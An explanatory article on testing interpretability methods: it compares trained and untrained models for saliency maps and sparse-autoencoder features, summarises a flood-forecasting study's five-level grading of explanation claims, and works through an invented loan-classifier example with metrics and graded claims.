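An untrained copy of a model has the same architecture but random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made the comparison between a trained model and its untrained copy well known. If both produce similar heatmaps for a photograph of an animal, the heatmaps can't be showing what the trained model learned. They may look convincing because they trace the animal's outline, but that outline is in the photograph regardless of what the model has learned.

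Researchers have run into the same problem with language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a language model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Another language model can then write a short description of each feature, and an automatic test scores how well the description predicts when the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) put their result in the title of their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. (Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.)

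Features from an untrained copy of a model, with random weights, can also score well, probably because text has structure before any training. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activity each time, so a feature might be active only for the word "bank". That feature is easy to describe and would score well, but it shows nothing about what the model learned in training. A high score for a trained model therefore means little unless it is clearly higher than the untrained copy's score.

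An explanation can pass this test and still be wrong, because a heatmap can change completely after training and still misdescribe the model. An explanation that stays similar after training may still be useful, since some models contain knowledge before training. *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this for flood models with built-in equations for the movement of water. Near the coast of Miami, storm surge received about as much credit in untrained copies of these models as in the trained ones. The models' response to surge might be right, but it came from the equations rather than from training.

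### Grading each claim

The flood study, from November 2026, also has a useful way to report results. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues trained four kinds of model to forecast water levels from rainfall, storm surge, tides and the operation of gates and pumps. Their explanations divide the forecast peak among these causes and describe how it would change with more rain or a higher sea. Since a real flood happens only once, nobody can observe the same flood with more rain. The researchers therefore used a simulator to run the same storms twice with one difference, then gave each type of explanation one of five grades:

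- *Supported*: it agrees with the simulator in every respect tested, and an untrained copy shows almost no response.
- *Supported in part*: it agrees in some respects, such as direction, but not in others, such as size.
- *Shown wrong*: it contradicts the simulator or does no better than assuming no effect.
- *Not checkable*: nothing exists to compare it with.
- *Not tested*: nobody made the comparison.

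The models' typical response to an added 25 millimeters of rain was between 71% and 97% of the simulator's. All four models' typical response was zero when the researchers raised the sea level at the outlet of a simulated coastal network or changed its gate, weir or pump. These results partly supported the explanations about rainfall and showed that those about surge and the coastal controls were wrong. No explanation was fully supported, and the researchers did not test tide attributions.

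Forecast accuracy would not have revealed these differences. Two of the models had almost the same accuracy on the coastal network. In the cases where adding rain raised the simulated peak, one of them predicted a lower peak about a fifth of the time, ten times as often as the other.

For the six real flood regions, the researchers graded the explanations of individual causes as not checkable. They had a test that uses only real observations, but they first tried it on the simulated network. There they deliberately altered some models' inputs to show only half of each change, and every altered model passed one version of the test. They concluded that passing it doesn't show that a model responds correctly. Many studies would benefit from trying to fool their own tests in this way.

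The grades measure how well an explanation matches real flooding, but a reader could easily think they measure how faithful it is to the model. If a model ignores storm surge, an attribution near zero for storm surge is faithful to the model even though it is wrong about floods. Studies that use these grades should therefore state whether each claim is about the model or the world.

### A sample report

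Suppose a lender has a classifier that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. A study explains the classifier with SHAP and a counterfactual search method. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Test data | 1,000 earlier borrowers, of whom 600 repaid and 400 defaulted |
| Held-out accuracy | 0.77, with a standard error of 0.01; always guessing "repay" gives 0.60 |
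| Training accuracy | 0.84 |
| Accuracy by true class | 0.85 for those who repaid (510 of 600); 0.65 for those who defaulted (260 of 400) |
| Errors by predicted class | 90 of the 350 "default" predictions; 140 of the 650 "repay" predictions |
| Calibration | Average confidence of 0.85, which is 0.08 above the accuracy |
| Explained inputs | All 1,000 test borrowers, none of them in the training data |
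| Validity of the counterfactuals | 0.80 on right predictions (616 of 770); 0.90 on wrong ones (207 of 230) |
| Label-based fidelity | 0.41; an explainer that always succeeded would score 0.54 |
| Random changes of the same size | Validity of 0.40 on right predictions and 0.60 on wrong ones; fidelity of 0.17 |
| Perfect model (a known rule on simulated borrowers) | Validity of 0.97; 0.38 for random changes |
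| Removing the top three SHAP features | Changes 45% of predictions; removing three random features changes 20% |
| Untrained copy | Its SHAP rankings have an average correlation of 0.05 with the model's |
| Five other models with accuracies of 0.76 to 0.78 | Average correlation between SHAP rankings of 0.55; income comes first in two of the five |

The explainer changes 82% of all predictions, about twice as many as random changes do, but a reader who saw only its fidelity of 0.41 might reject it. That fidelity would have been slightly higher if the explainer had failed more often on the model's mistakes. The validity of 0.97 on the known rule suggests that the remaining failures are related to the trained model's complexity.

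The error rate within each predicted class matters most to applicants. The model would refuse 350 of these borrowers, of whom 90, or 26%, repaid their loans. So about a quarter of the people who receive a counterfactual after a refusal would be people the lender should have accepted. They need someone to review the decision more than advice about raising their income. The 26% may not hold for new applicants, because the test data include only people who received loans in the past.

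The study would then grade its main claims:

| Claim | Subject | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The valid counterfactuals change the decision | This model | Supported | The researchers ran the model on each one |
| SHAP ranks the features by their importance to the decision | This model | Supported in part | The top three matter more than random features, but the study did not test their order |
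| Any equally accurate model would give the same reasons | Other models | Shown wrong | The five other models rank the features differently |
| Applicants who follow a counterfactual will repay | The world | Not checkable | The data include nobody who followed one |
| The explanations help staff find wrongful refusals | The lender's staff | Not tested | The study did not include any staff |

To test the fourth claim, the lender would have to lend to applicants who followed the advice and wait to see whether they repaid. Testing the fifth would take a much shorter experiment, in which some staff review refusals with the explanations and others review the same refusals without them.
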